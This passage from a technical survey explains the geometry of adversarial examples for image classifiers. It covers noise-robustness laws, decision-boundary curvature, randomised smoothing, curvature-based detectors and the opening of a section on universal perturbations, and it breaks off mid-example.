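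They then measured both lengths for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, using images scaled to length 1. A linear machine that separated handwritten 4s from 5s had an average distance to the boundary of 0.08 and tolerated random noise of length 0.97. For photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94. The ratios are about 12 and 24, which match 0.43√d. Machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries had ratios of 10 to 11 on the digits and 22 to 24 on the photographs, so the law seemed to hold for some curved boundaries too.

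The law relates the size of the minimal perturbation to the amount of random noise a classifier tolerates, but it doesn't determine either one. In the toy example, the minimal perturbation stayed the same size as the images grew, while the tolerance to noise increased. Real networks may behave differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments in which adversarial examples became easier to construct as the input dimension rose. It does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

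### Semi-random noise

Fawzi and colleagues introduced semi-random noise to cover the range between random noise and adversarial perturbations. They draw an m-dimensional subspace at random and look for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the label. If m = 1, the subspace is a random line, and the only choice is how far to move along it in either direction. If m = d, the subspace is the whole input space, and the result is the minimal adversarial perturbation.

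When the boundary is flat, the best direction within the subspace is the projection of the normal vector onto it. The squared length of this projection is the sum of m squared coordinates that average 1/d each, so it is about m/d. The shortest perturbation in the subspace therefore has a length of about

√(d/m) × ρ.

Because of the square root, even a small random subspace contains a much shorter adversarial perturbation than a single random direction does. With 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is only 10 times as long as the minimal one. For GoogLeNet, its length would be about 950, or 2.5 brightness levels per pixel value, which is hard to see in a photograph. Ten of the 150,528 dimensions are enough to reduce the factor from 388, for a single random direction, to 123.

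This result is also evidence against the proposal by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated "pockets". If the boundary is nearly flat, almost every random subspace of moderate dimension contains a small adversarial perturbation, so many different perturbations can fool a network on a given image.

An attacker who can choose the subspace does even better. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves that a random k-dimensional subspace captures about √(k/d) of the length of the classifier's gradient, which is another form of the same law. But if the gradients at different images lie mostly in a few common directions, the subspace spanned by those directions captures a large share of the gradient at most images, even when k is a tiny fraction of d.

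### Curved boundaries

A random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so an image must move a long way in that direction to reach it. Over that distance, a slight bend in the boundary can make a large difference. One example is an ImageNet-sized input at a distance of 1 from a spherical boundary of radius 100.

If the image is inside the sphere, the boundary curves around it. An image that moves at a right angle to the shortest path reaches the sphere after a distance of √(100² − 99²) ≈ 14, so random noise needs to be only about 14 times as long as the minimal perturbation, instead of 388 times. If the image is outside the sphere, the boundary curves away from it. A straight path then hits the sphere only if its component along the normal is at least 0.14. A random direction has a component of about 0.0026, so practically all random noise misses the sphere, however long it is.

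At a sideways distance s, a boundary of curvature κ is about κs²/2 from its tangent plane. Random noise travels about √d × ρ, so the gap grows to about κdρ²/2. This gap is small compared with ρ only if κρ is much smaller than 2/d, which is about 1/75,000 on ImageNet. Semi-random noise travels a shorter distance, which raises the limit to 2m/d.

To turn this into a theorem, Fawzi and colleagues defined curvature for the boundary between two classes at a time. They ignored the other classes because corners where several classes meet would have infinite curvature. At each point on the boundary, they took the largest ball that touches the point and lies entirely in one class's region, did the same on the other side, and kept the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius along the boundary.

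For a flat boundary or widely separated spheres of equal size, κ is the ordinary curvature. But κ also depends on how narrow a region is. If one class occupies a slab of width w between two flat faces, no ball wider than w fits inside it, so κ is at least 2/w even though neither face bends. The principal curvatures don't depend on this width, because they describe only the bending at a single point.

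Theorem 2 of the paper concerns the predicted class and one other class, at a distance ρ. It assumes a smooth boundary with

κρ ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) × (m/d).

Let R be the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace, divided by ρ. With probability above 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625 κρζ₂d/m) √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ R ≤ (1 + 2.25 κρζ₂d/m) √ζ₂ √(d/m).

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ allow for an unlucky choice of subspace. They depend on m and on δ, which sets the accepted risk of failure:

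ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

Both approach 1 as m grows. Under the curvature condition, the first bracket is at least 0.875 and the second at most 1.45.

The proof replaces the boundary with two balls that touch it at the point nearest the image. One ball lies in the other class's region, so a perturbation that enters it changes the label, which gives the upper bound. The other lies in the image's own region, so the label cannot change while the perturbed image stays inside it, which gives the lower bound. In a suitable plane, each ball becomes a circle, and the proof compares the distance to the circle with the distance to its tangent line, which the flat-boundary law gives.

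Corollary 1 extends the result to L classes. It excludes classes too far away to matter and requires the curvature condition to hold on the boundary with each remaining class. With probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)δ, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is then between 0.875√ζ₁√(d/m) and 1.45√ζ₂√(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space.

### Measurements on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law on two LeNet networks and on VGG-F and VGG-19, two ImageNet networks from the University of Oxford. They took 1,000 random images for each network and drew a new subspace for each image. They used a method similar to DeepFool to search for the shortest perturbation in the subspace and the shortest one overall. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ratio of the first length to the second, divided by √(d/m). The mean should be 1 if the law holds.

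| m/d | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

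The largest deviation is 10%, for the CIFAR-10 network at m/d = 1/100, where the shortest perturbation was 11 times the minimal length instead of 10. The large spread on MNIST is mostly due to chance, because a hundredth of 784 dimensions is only about 8, and a perfectly flat boundary would produce a similar spread.

The agreement is impressive, but the table has two limitations. First, it omits m = 1, the case of purely random noise that the law was meant to explain. The smallest subspace tested on ImageNet has about 1,500 dimensions. Second, both lengths come from the same kind of search, which may overestimate them. The error cancels if both are too long by the same factor, but if the search overestimates the unrestricted minimum more, the true ratio is larger than the table suggests. In later comparisons, DeepFool's distances were about three times too long on some deeper networks.

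The paper illustrates the effect of purely random noise with pictures. In one example, VGG-F labels a cauliflower an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random noise is clearly visible, the semi-random noise with m = 10 is much fainter, and the adversarial perturbation is fainter still.

Other pictures show slices through the input space, each in the plane that contains the minimal perturbation and a random direction. The boundary between any two classes looks nearly straight, with sharp corners where the boundaries of different classes meet. But the VGG-F slice extends only 100 to 150 times the minimal distance to either side, and random noise would have to travel about 390 times that distance to reach the boundary. The MNIST slice covers less than 8 times the minimal distance, while the law predicts 28. Only the CIFAR-10 slice extends beyond the predicted distance.

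In a last demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues hid text in a photograph. They built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes, with a dimension of about d/228. If this subspace behaved like a random one, the smallest perturbation in it that changes the label would be about 15 times as long as the smallest one in any direction. They found a combination of the words that is invisible in a picture of a flowerpot but makes the network label it a pineapple. They note that a subspace made of words is not random, so this example illustrates the law beyond random subspaces but does not test the theorem.

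### What the theorem covers

The theorem would explain these measurements if the networks met its condition. The table below gives the theorem's values for an ImageNet input with δ = 0.05. At this δ, the bounds for a single pair of classes hold with a probability of at least 80%.

| Subspace dimension m | √(d/m) | Range for a flat boundary | Largest allowed κρ | Smallest allowed ball radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
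| 1 | 388 | 120 to 12,800 | 0.0000000012 | 820 million × ρ |
| 150 | 32 | 28 to 37 | 0.00014 | 7,000 × ρ |
| 1,505 | 10 | 9.6 to 10.5 | 0.0018 | 550 × ρ |

For random noise (m = 1), κρ must be at most about one billionth. If the distance to the boundary is 95, as for GoogLeNet, the balls on either side must have a radius of almost 80 billion. By comparison, the two most distant images with pixel values between 0 and 255 are only about 99,000 apart. No one has shown that a trained network's boundary is anywhere near this flat.

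The condition is so strict because the theorem has to allow for random directions with an unusually small component along the boundary's normal. Even if the boundary is flat, noise in one random direction out of twenty must be at least 16 times longer than √d × ρ to cross it. The theorem's general formula raises this factor to 33, and the condition requires the boundary to stay nearly flat over that whole distance.

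The corollary's probability guarantee also fails when there are many classes. With δ = 0.05, the expression 1 − 4(L + 2)δ is about −199 for 1,000 classes and is negative even for ten, so the corollary guarantees nothing in either case. A probability of 95% with 1,000 classes requires δ ≈ 0.0000125. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, this smaller δ loosens the bounds only slightly, and the shortest perturbation is between 8 and 16 times the minimal length. For a single random direction, the upper bound rises to 74 million times the minimal length, which is too large to be useful.

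The version that Fawzi and colleagues published at NIPS in December 2016 has the same curvature condition, constants and probability as the preprint. Its table starts at m/d = 1/4 and omits the preprint's column for m = d. This removes no evidence, because the entries in that column equal 1 by definition.

The authors did not estimate κ, which they considered too difficult in high dimensions. Instead, they measured how sharply the curves in the VGG-F slice bend, and reported that these values would satisfy the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. They acknowledged that a curve in one plane does not determine κ. VGG networks also consist of piecewise linear functions, so their boundaries have creases. No ball fits into the sharp side of a crease, so κ is infinite and the theorem does not strictly apply.

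The proof works under a weaker condition than the theorem assumes, because it uses only the balls that touch at the boundary point nearest the image. Creases elsewhere in the boundary don't affect the proof if they stay outside these balls. For random noise, though, the balls must still have an enormous radius. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues omitted the curvature condition when they restated both laws for nonlinear classifiers. The review also reports that network boundaries are strongly curved in a few directions, which makes the original condition even less likely to hold.

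### Flatness in most directions

A random direction has only a tiny component along any particular direction, so a few strongly curved directions should hardly change the effect of random noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) therefore use a weaker condition in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. Within a certain radius of the image, the boundary must stay between two planes parallel to its tangent plane at the point nearest the image, one on each side at a distance of γρ. The square-root law then holds, with its bounds widened by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

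This condition allows creases and only needs to hold with high probability over the noise. But "locally flat" is still a strong requirement, because the radius must be at least as large as the noise, which on ImageNet is hundreds of times ρ.

Franceschi and colleagues also tested purely random noise on a large network, which the 2016 table had not done. They looked for the noise size at which 1.5% of random samples changed the label. They fitted one constant to a linear classifier of MNIST digits, then used it unchanged to predict the results for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs, using DeepFool to compute the distances. In L2, their formula gives a noise size of about 0.5√d times the minimal length, or roughly 200 times. The predictions closely matched the measurements in this and the other norms they tried.

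The EPFL researchers also reduced the number of brightness levels in 8,000 ImageNet photographs. Rounding errors behave roughly like random noise, so the theory predicts how coarse the rounding can be before the classifier's label changes. Most of the images kept their label with only eight levels (3 bits), as the theory had predicted.

Franceschi and colleagues also showed that, for Gaussian noise whose components may be correlated, the factor depends on how much of the noise lies along the normal vector. If all of it does, the factor √d disappears. To test this, they added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. The ratio of random to minimal length mostly stayed between √d/2 and 2√d, but it exceeded 2√d for some images with large white areas. They suspected that such areas are often background, and that the positions of the white pixels are therefore related to the direction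 of the boundary.

More recent measurements support the idea that random directions miss most of the curvature. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) computed the curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found it notably smaller within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial perturbations. They did not test the √(d/m) law, but their result helps explain how the law can hold when the boundary as a whole is not flat.

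### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The law also works in reverse, because the error rate in random noise reveals how far away a flat boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) developed this idea at Google in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary lies at a distance of

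−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, about 24 times as much. An apparently harmless error rate of 1% in heavy noise is enough to imply a very small adversarial perturbation.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, that error was about as far away as the formula predicts for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Training on noisy images and adversarial training both improved tolerance to noise and increased the distance to the boundary,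 but each had more effect on the property it targeted.

This is better evidence for the original √d law than the 2016 table, because it uses fully random noise and several large networks. It does not prove that the boundary is flat everywhere. The search gives only upper bounds on the distance, and it stopped at a distance of 1. Individual images can differ from the pattern. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle", which implied that an image with that label lay at distance 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

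Ford and colleagues also used a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, if a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, in which the median distance equals this limit. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, at least half of the noisy copies are thus within 0.23 of an error. Raising the median distance to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate to about one in 3.5 million.

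The inequality has no curvature condition and no loose constants, but it limits how far errors can be from noisy images, whereas the EPFL theorem measures distance from the clean image. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the limit, so at their error rates a differently shaped boundary could have moved errors only slightly further from the noisy images. To move them much further, the networks would have had to make fewer mistakes in noise.

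Ford and colleagues recommended that researchers who propose a defence also report its accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. This test needs no gradients, so it can expose a defence that only makes the gradients uninformative.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses the relation between noise and distance as a defence. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and outputs the most common label. The vote is itself a classifier, and its robustness has a guaranteed minimum. If the winning label has a probability p above one half under the noise, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

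σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote.

The guarantee comes from the worst case. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies falls in the region of inputs that receive the winning label. A perturbation of length r moves the centre of the noise, which can lower this share. The share falls most if the region has a flat boundary and the perturbation points straight at it. It then becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which remains above one half as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). A region of any other shape loses less, so the guarantee applies whatever the curvature of the network's boundary.

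For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise on an ImageNet input has a typical length of 0.25 × 388 = 97, so the network must classify images under noise 167 times longer than the guaranteed distance. Stronger noise extends the guarantee only if the network still recognises the images. In practice, one must also estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, which makes each prediction computationally intensive and leaves a small chance that the stated distance is too large. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the boundary of the underlying network may still pass very close to the original image.

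## The shape of decision boundaries around natural images

Networks respond to random noise as if the decision boundary were nearly flat, but universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most images, suggested to the EPFL group that the boundary was strongly curved. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, called this a "seeming paradox". The group tried to resolve it by measuring the boundary near natural images. The measurements appeared at CVPR in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), a year after the preprint *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. The paper examines whether each class occupies a single connected region and how the boundary of that region bends.

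### Paths within a region

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it. Networks with piecewise linear units divide the input space into linear pieces whose number can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so a class could occupy many separate fragments. The common belief at the time was that classes did, with the fragments concentrated around the data. Fawzi and colleagues found the question of whether class regions are connected too complex to settle by theory, so they wrote an algorithm that takes two images with the same label and searches for a path between them that stays inside the class region.

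1. Draw a straight line between the two images and classify closely spaced points along it. If they all have the right label, the path is complete.
2. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the line. If its label is wrong, add the smallest perturbation that gives it the right one.
3. Apply the same procedure to the line from the first image to this new point, and to the line from there to the second image.

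The finished path is a chain of straight segments. The spacing between the points tested was about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the original images.

Fawzi and colleagues ran three tests on CaffeNet, each on 1,000 pairs of images. In the first, both images were ImageNet validation photographs to which the network gave the same label. The second paired a photograph with one from another class, adversarially perturbed so that the network gave both the same label. The third paired a photograph with random noise perturbed in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were similar. The images that a network labels "puma" thus seem to lie in one connected region, whether they are photographs of pumas, perturbed photographs of something else or perturbed noise.

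The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. A path with a single bend in the middle can be that short and still stray from the line by 0.7% of its length. For two images 50,000 apart, this is a detour of about 350, or less than one brightness level per pixel value. The detours are small because step 2 is itself an adversarial attack. If a tiny change can give almost any image almost any label, then a point of the desired region lies close to almost every point on the line. The connectedness of the regions is therefore closely related to the network's vulnerability. The tests check that the segments between the corrected points also stay inside the region, which the attack does not guarantee.

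Testing points along a path cannot prove that the whole path stays inside one class's region. For images 50,000 apart, the tested points are about 5 apart, so a strip of another class narrower than that could go unnoticed. By comparison, DeepFool's average distance to the boundary for CaffeNet corresponds to about 135. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal certificate, but considered the sampling conservative, especially for networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which limits how sharply the boundary can bend. They wrote in the preprint that a path always exists, but changed this in the CVPR version to say that the evidence "hints" at it.

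The conclusion also depends on which pairs were tested. If all of 1,000 random pairs are connected, the share of unconnected pairs of that kind is probably below 0.3%. But the tests would miss a small isolated fragment that contains no photographs and that the attack never reaches. A failed search would not have proved that a region is disconnected, because the algorithm might have missed a path. A connected region can also have holes, and *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether these regions do.

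The classification regions are not convex. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as every region of a linear classifier does. Fawzi and colleagues mixed images with the same label in random proportions and classified the results with a ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. Mixtures of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The 80% figure is for single points on the line between two images, so the share of pairs whose entire line stays inside the region can be no higher. A change of label is not necessarily an error, since a blend of five photographs may not look like any of them.

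In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues also described the regions as "hollow". Classifiers are as easy to fool on random images as on natural ones, which suggests that most of a region's volume lies near its boundary. An ordinary ball has the same property in 150,000 dimensions, where practically all its volume lies in an outer shell with a thickness of 0.01% of the radius.

Later experiments support connectedness under a stricter condition. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths between images along which GoogLeNet keeps the same label with near-certain confidence. They took the point of highest loss on the straight line between two images and moved it only at right angles to the line until the loss was low. For two photographs of the same class, one such correction was typically enough to keep the loss along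 the path below 0.001, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9% for the class. The correction changed pixel values by at most 1% to 5% of the image's maximum.

The path between a photograph of a golf ball and an image of a revolver that the network had been made to label "golf ball" needed several corrections. Vrabel and colleagues then compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs in which one image was adversarial. The median of the highest loss along the straight line between the two images was 1.79 for the first group and 5.99 for the second, which means the network assigned the class probabilities of about 17% and 0.25%. Adversarial images thus seem to belong to the same connected region as real ones, but the path between an adversarial image and a real one is less direct than the path between two real images.

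Vrabel and colleagues also found connecting paths in an untrained ResNet-18. They conjecture that inputs with the same prediction are connected even in networks with random weights. Their proof sketch uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells of a grid join into one cluster. In a high-dimensional grid, each cell has so many neighbours that the filled cells join up even when they are sparse. If the conjecture is right, connectedness is mainly an effect of high dimension and reveals little about what a network has learned.

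### Normal and principal curvature

For an image of class i and a neighbouring class j, we can measure how the boundary between the two classes bends using the function F(z) = fⱼ(z) − fᵢ(z). F is negative at the image and zero on the boundary. Its gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary, and its Hessian H, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes from point to point.

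At a boundary point z, choose a direction v that runs along the boundary. The plane that contains v and the normal vector cuts the boundary in a curve, and the curvature of that curve is the normal curvature in direction v:

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖₂² ‖∇F(z)‖₂).

Subtracting the scores in this order makes κ positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as before. Fawzi and colleagues set their sign convention through drawings, which match the one used here.

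Suppose an image with two pixel values lies at (0, 0), and F(x, y) = y − 1 + 0.1x². The boundary F = 0 is the curve y = 1 − 0.1x², and its nearest point to the image is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. The gradient there is (0, 1), with length 1, and the only nonzero entry of the Hessian is 0.2, the second derivative in x. The curvature in the direction v = (1, 0) is therefore 0.2, that of a circle of radius 5. A diagonal perturbation, which changes both values equally, reaches this boundary at a length of 1.30, compared with 1.41 for the flat boundary y = 1. If the coefficient 0.1 is changed to −0.1, the curvature is −0.2, the boundary bends away from the image, and the diagonal perturbation needs a length of 1.59.

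For images with d pixel values, the boundary has d − 1 principal directions at each point. The first is the direction of greatest curvature, and each later one has the greatest curvature among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The curvatures in these directions, called the principal curvatures, are eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖₂, where P removes a vector's component along the normal. The curvature in any other direction, given by a unit vector v, is an average of the principal curvatures weighted by the squared components of v along the principal directions.

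This definition requires a smooth boundary, but the boundaries of many networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, point out that the true curvature of such a boundary is zero or undefined everywhere. The numerical calculation effectively rounds off the creases, so it gives the curvature of a smooth approximation, and the values depend partly on the amount of smoothing.

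### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues studied the decision boundaries of LeNet and NIN near 1,000 random CIFAR-10 validation images. For each image, they used the minimal perturbation to find the nearest boundary point and computed all 3,071 principal curvatures there. They then averaged the curvature profiles across images. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. A small number were clearly positive or negative, and the profile leaned towards negative values.

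This largely resolves the paradox. A few large curvatures hardly affect random noise, but the boundary looks very different to a perturbation along one of the strongly curved directions. The 2026 measurements by Paiton and colleagues fit the same profile.

A network can have a flat decision boundary without being a linear function, as Fawzi and colleagues stressed in their review. For example, if u = w·x + b, the function F = u + u³ is strongly nonlinear, but it is zero exactly where u is zero, which is a hyperplane. Low curvature is therefore only weak evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

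Decision boundaries can be strongly curved even in untrained networks. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied networks with random weights. They found that the boundary's largest principal curvatures, both positive and negative, grew exponentially with depth when the weights were large enough for nearby inputs to drift apart from layer to layer. The EPFL study covered trained networks and curvature in all directions, including the many flat ones.

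The negative bias appeared for different images, for both networks, and on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. It agrees with the experiment on mixtures, because a convex region has no negative curvature anywhere on its boundary. Part of the bias may come from where the researchers measured. At the boundary point nearest an image, positive curvature cannot exceed 1 divided by the distance to the boundary, while negative curvature has no such limit. If positive curvature were any greater, the boundary would bend toward the image so sharply that some other point would be nearer.

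The boundary can bend away from the images on both sides, even though a stretch that bends away from one side bends towards the other. Moosavi Dezfooli explains that natural images are so sparse in the input space that two of them never lie exactly opposite each other across the boundary. Each image therefore faces its own stretch of boundary, which can bend away from it.

### Curved directions that images share

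To find out whether the strongly curved directions differ from image to image, Fawzi and colleagues computed the most curved principal directions for each of 100 random training images and made them the columns of a matrix. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors, and kept the leading ones as the shared directions u₁, u₂ and so on.

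They tested these directions on 1,000 validation images not used to compute them. For each shared direction, they divided the magnitude of the LeNet boundary's curvature by its average magnitude in random directions. The ratio was well above 1 for the leading directions, so 100 images were enough to find directions in which the boundary also bends strongly near other images. As images, the first few directions look like Gabor filters, which are small striped patches used in signal processing to detect edges. The ratio ignores the sign of the curvature, but Fawzi, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) attribute universal perturbations to shared directions in which the curvature is positive.

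Two further tests linked the shared directions to the network's sensitivity. Both used the subspace S spanned by the first 200 shared directions, about 6.5% of the 3,072 input dimensions. In the first test, Fawzi and colleagues added random noise to validation images, either within S or perpendicular to it. LeNet changed its label far more often when the noise lay within S.

Second, they projected several kinds of vector onto S and divided the length of each projection by the length of the original vector. A ratio of 1 would mean the vector lies entirely in S.

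| Vector | LeNet | NIN |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random perturbations matches the value expected by chance, √(200/3,072), or about 0.255. Adversarial perturbations have a much larger component in S. For LeNet, S contains 0.64² = 41% of their squared length, compared with 6.5% for random noise. The other 59% lies outside S, so the 200 shared directions that span S account for a large part of the network's vulnerability but not all of it.

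The differences between images lie almost entirely outside S, so moving from one image to another mostly follows directions in which the boundary is flat. This helps to explain why the paths are nearly straight. An image's gradient describes how brightness changes from one pixel to the next, and adding a small multiple of it shifts the picture slightly. The gradient's component in S is no larger than expected by chance, which is consistent with a network that is robust to small shifts.

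The curvature of the boundary is a reason to expect adversarial perturbations to overlap with S. Where the boundary bends in some direction, its normal vector turns along that direction from one point to the next. If the boundary bends in the same few directions near many images, the normal vectors at those images will differ mainly along these directions. Minimal perturbations point along the normal vectors, so they will have large components in these directions.

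Jetley and colleagues repeated the analysis at the University of Oxford and found that the network also needs these directions to classify images correctly. They projected images onto the most curved directions for each class and ran the network on the results. A relatively small number of these directions was often enough to achieve most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. In one example, adding or subtracting the most positively curved pattern for "frog" made the network classify a bird as a frog. The most negatively curved pattern for "ship" made it misclassify ships. Moving along the flattest direction for "automobile" barely changed the score for a truck.

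They also obtained equally useful directions from a collection of DeepFool perturbations, without calculating curvature. This weakens the case that curvature is a separate cause of vulnerability. Curvature may simply mark the patterns to which the network responds most strongly, which can be found just as well by analyzing gradients.

If the vulnerable directions are also the useful ones, removing them should reduce accuracy, and attacks should still succeed in the directions that remain. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels on each side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%. DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network changed 33% of the labels, down from 100%. Multiplying the perturbations by five raised the figure to 94%, though their norm was still only about 1%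 of an image's norm.

### Detecting perturbed images

Fawzi and colleagues used the negative bias to detect adversarial images. Near a natural image, the average of the principal curvatures is usually negative. A minimal adversarial perturbation moves the image just across the boundary, to the other side of the same stretch. Seen from there, the boundary bends towards the image, and the average is positive. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the average had the expected sign for 97% of the original images and 96% of the perturbed ones with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NIN. (The table in the preprint and the thesis labels the signs the wrong way round.)

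Computing every principal curvature is impractical for ImageNet, but the detector uses only their average. This is approximately the mean of vᵀGv over random unit vectors v, where G = PHP/‖∇F‖₂, and can be estimated from a limited number of these vectors. To make the method practical, the detector evaluates G at the image itself, assuming the boundary is close by, and averages the result over the boundaries with all other classes. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector classifies the image as perturbed. It then estimates the original label as the class whose boundary has the highest positive curvature.

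With the best threshold, the detector identified DeepFool perturbations on GoogLeNet with more than 95% accuracy. With a threshold of zero, it recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. It outperformed an earlier detector, SafetyNet, and required no training on perturbed images.

However, DeepFool's perturbations are easy for this method to detect because they stop just beyond the boundary. The two highest scores are then nearly equal, so simply checking the gap between them might also catch many of these images. When Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two and five times as long, detection became less accurate, so they recommended the method for very small perturbations, alongside other detectors. A perturbation five times GoogLeNet's average distance is still very hard to see, with a length of about 475, or 1.2 brightness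 levels per pixel value.

Vrabel and colleagues later built a detector from their work on connecting paths. It records the loss along the straight line from an image to a reference image of the predicted class, and a trained classifier uses this curve and the network's scores to decide whether the image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, it identified DeepFool examples with 91.4% accuracy and Carlini and Wagner's with 93.7%, compared with 86.1% and 86.8% for the best of five earlier detectors. On fast gradient sign examples, its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 99.6% for the best earlier detector. Vrabel and colleagues note that attacks designed against a particular defence usually fool it easily, and detectors have generally done no better against attackers who knew about them.

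## Universal perturbations: one change that fools most images

DeepFool has to compute a new perturbation for every image. In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that a single perturbation can change the labels a classifier gives to most photographs it is added to. An attacker who has one doesn't need to know the image in advance or compute anything more.

### Two conditions and an algorithm

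A perturbation v is universal for a classifier k if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v in a chosen norm. In the second, P is the probability over natural images x, so the left side is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. For example, with the L-infinity norm and with ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, no pixel value may change by more than 10, and the predicted label must change for at least 80% of images.

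The EPFL group limited perturbations to 2,000 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity, each about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average ImageNet image. An L2 length of 2,000 is about 5 brightness levels per pixel value, which is hard to see in most photographs. This L2 limit is about twenty times DeepFool's average distance for GoogLeNet, so a perturbation that works on most images has to be much larger than one made for a single image. It is far smaller than the L2 length of about 37,000 that random noise would need if the boundary were flat.

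The algorithm starts with v = 0 and takes a set of training images one by one.

1. If v already changes the image's label, go to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra change that takes the image plus v across the decision boundary.
3. Add this change to v. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.

In L2, the last step shortens v without changing its direction. In L-infinity, it sets any entry above ξ to ξ and any entry below −ξ to −ξ. After each pass through the set, the algorithm measures the fooling rate and stops if the rate exceeds the target.

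Suppose each image has only two pixel values, and the perturbation v = (a, b) has an L-infinity limit of 3. The decision boundary near each image is flat. Image A's label changes when a ≥ 2.5, image B's when 0.8a + 0.6b ≥ 4, and image C's when b ≥ 2.8.

- **Image A:** the shortest step is (2.5, 0), so v = (2.5, 0).
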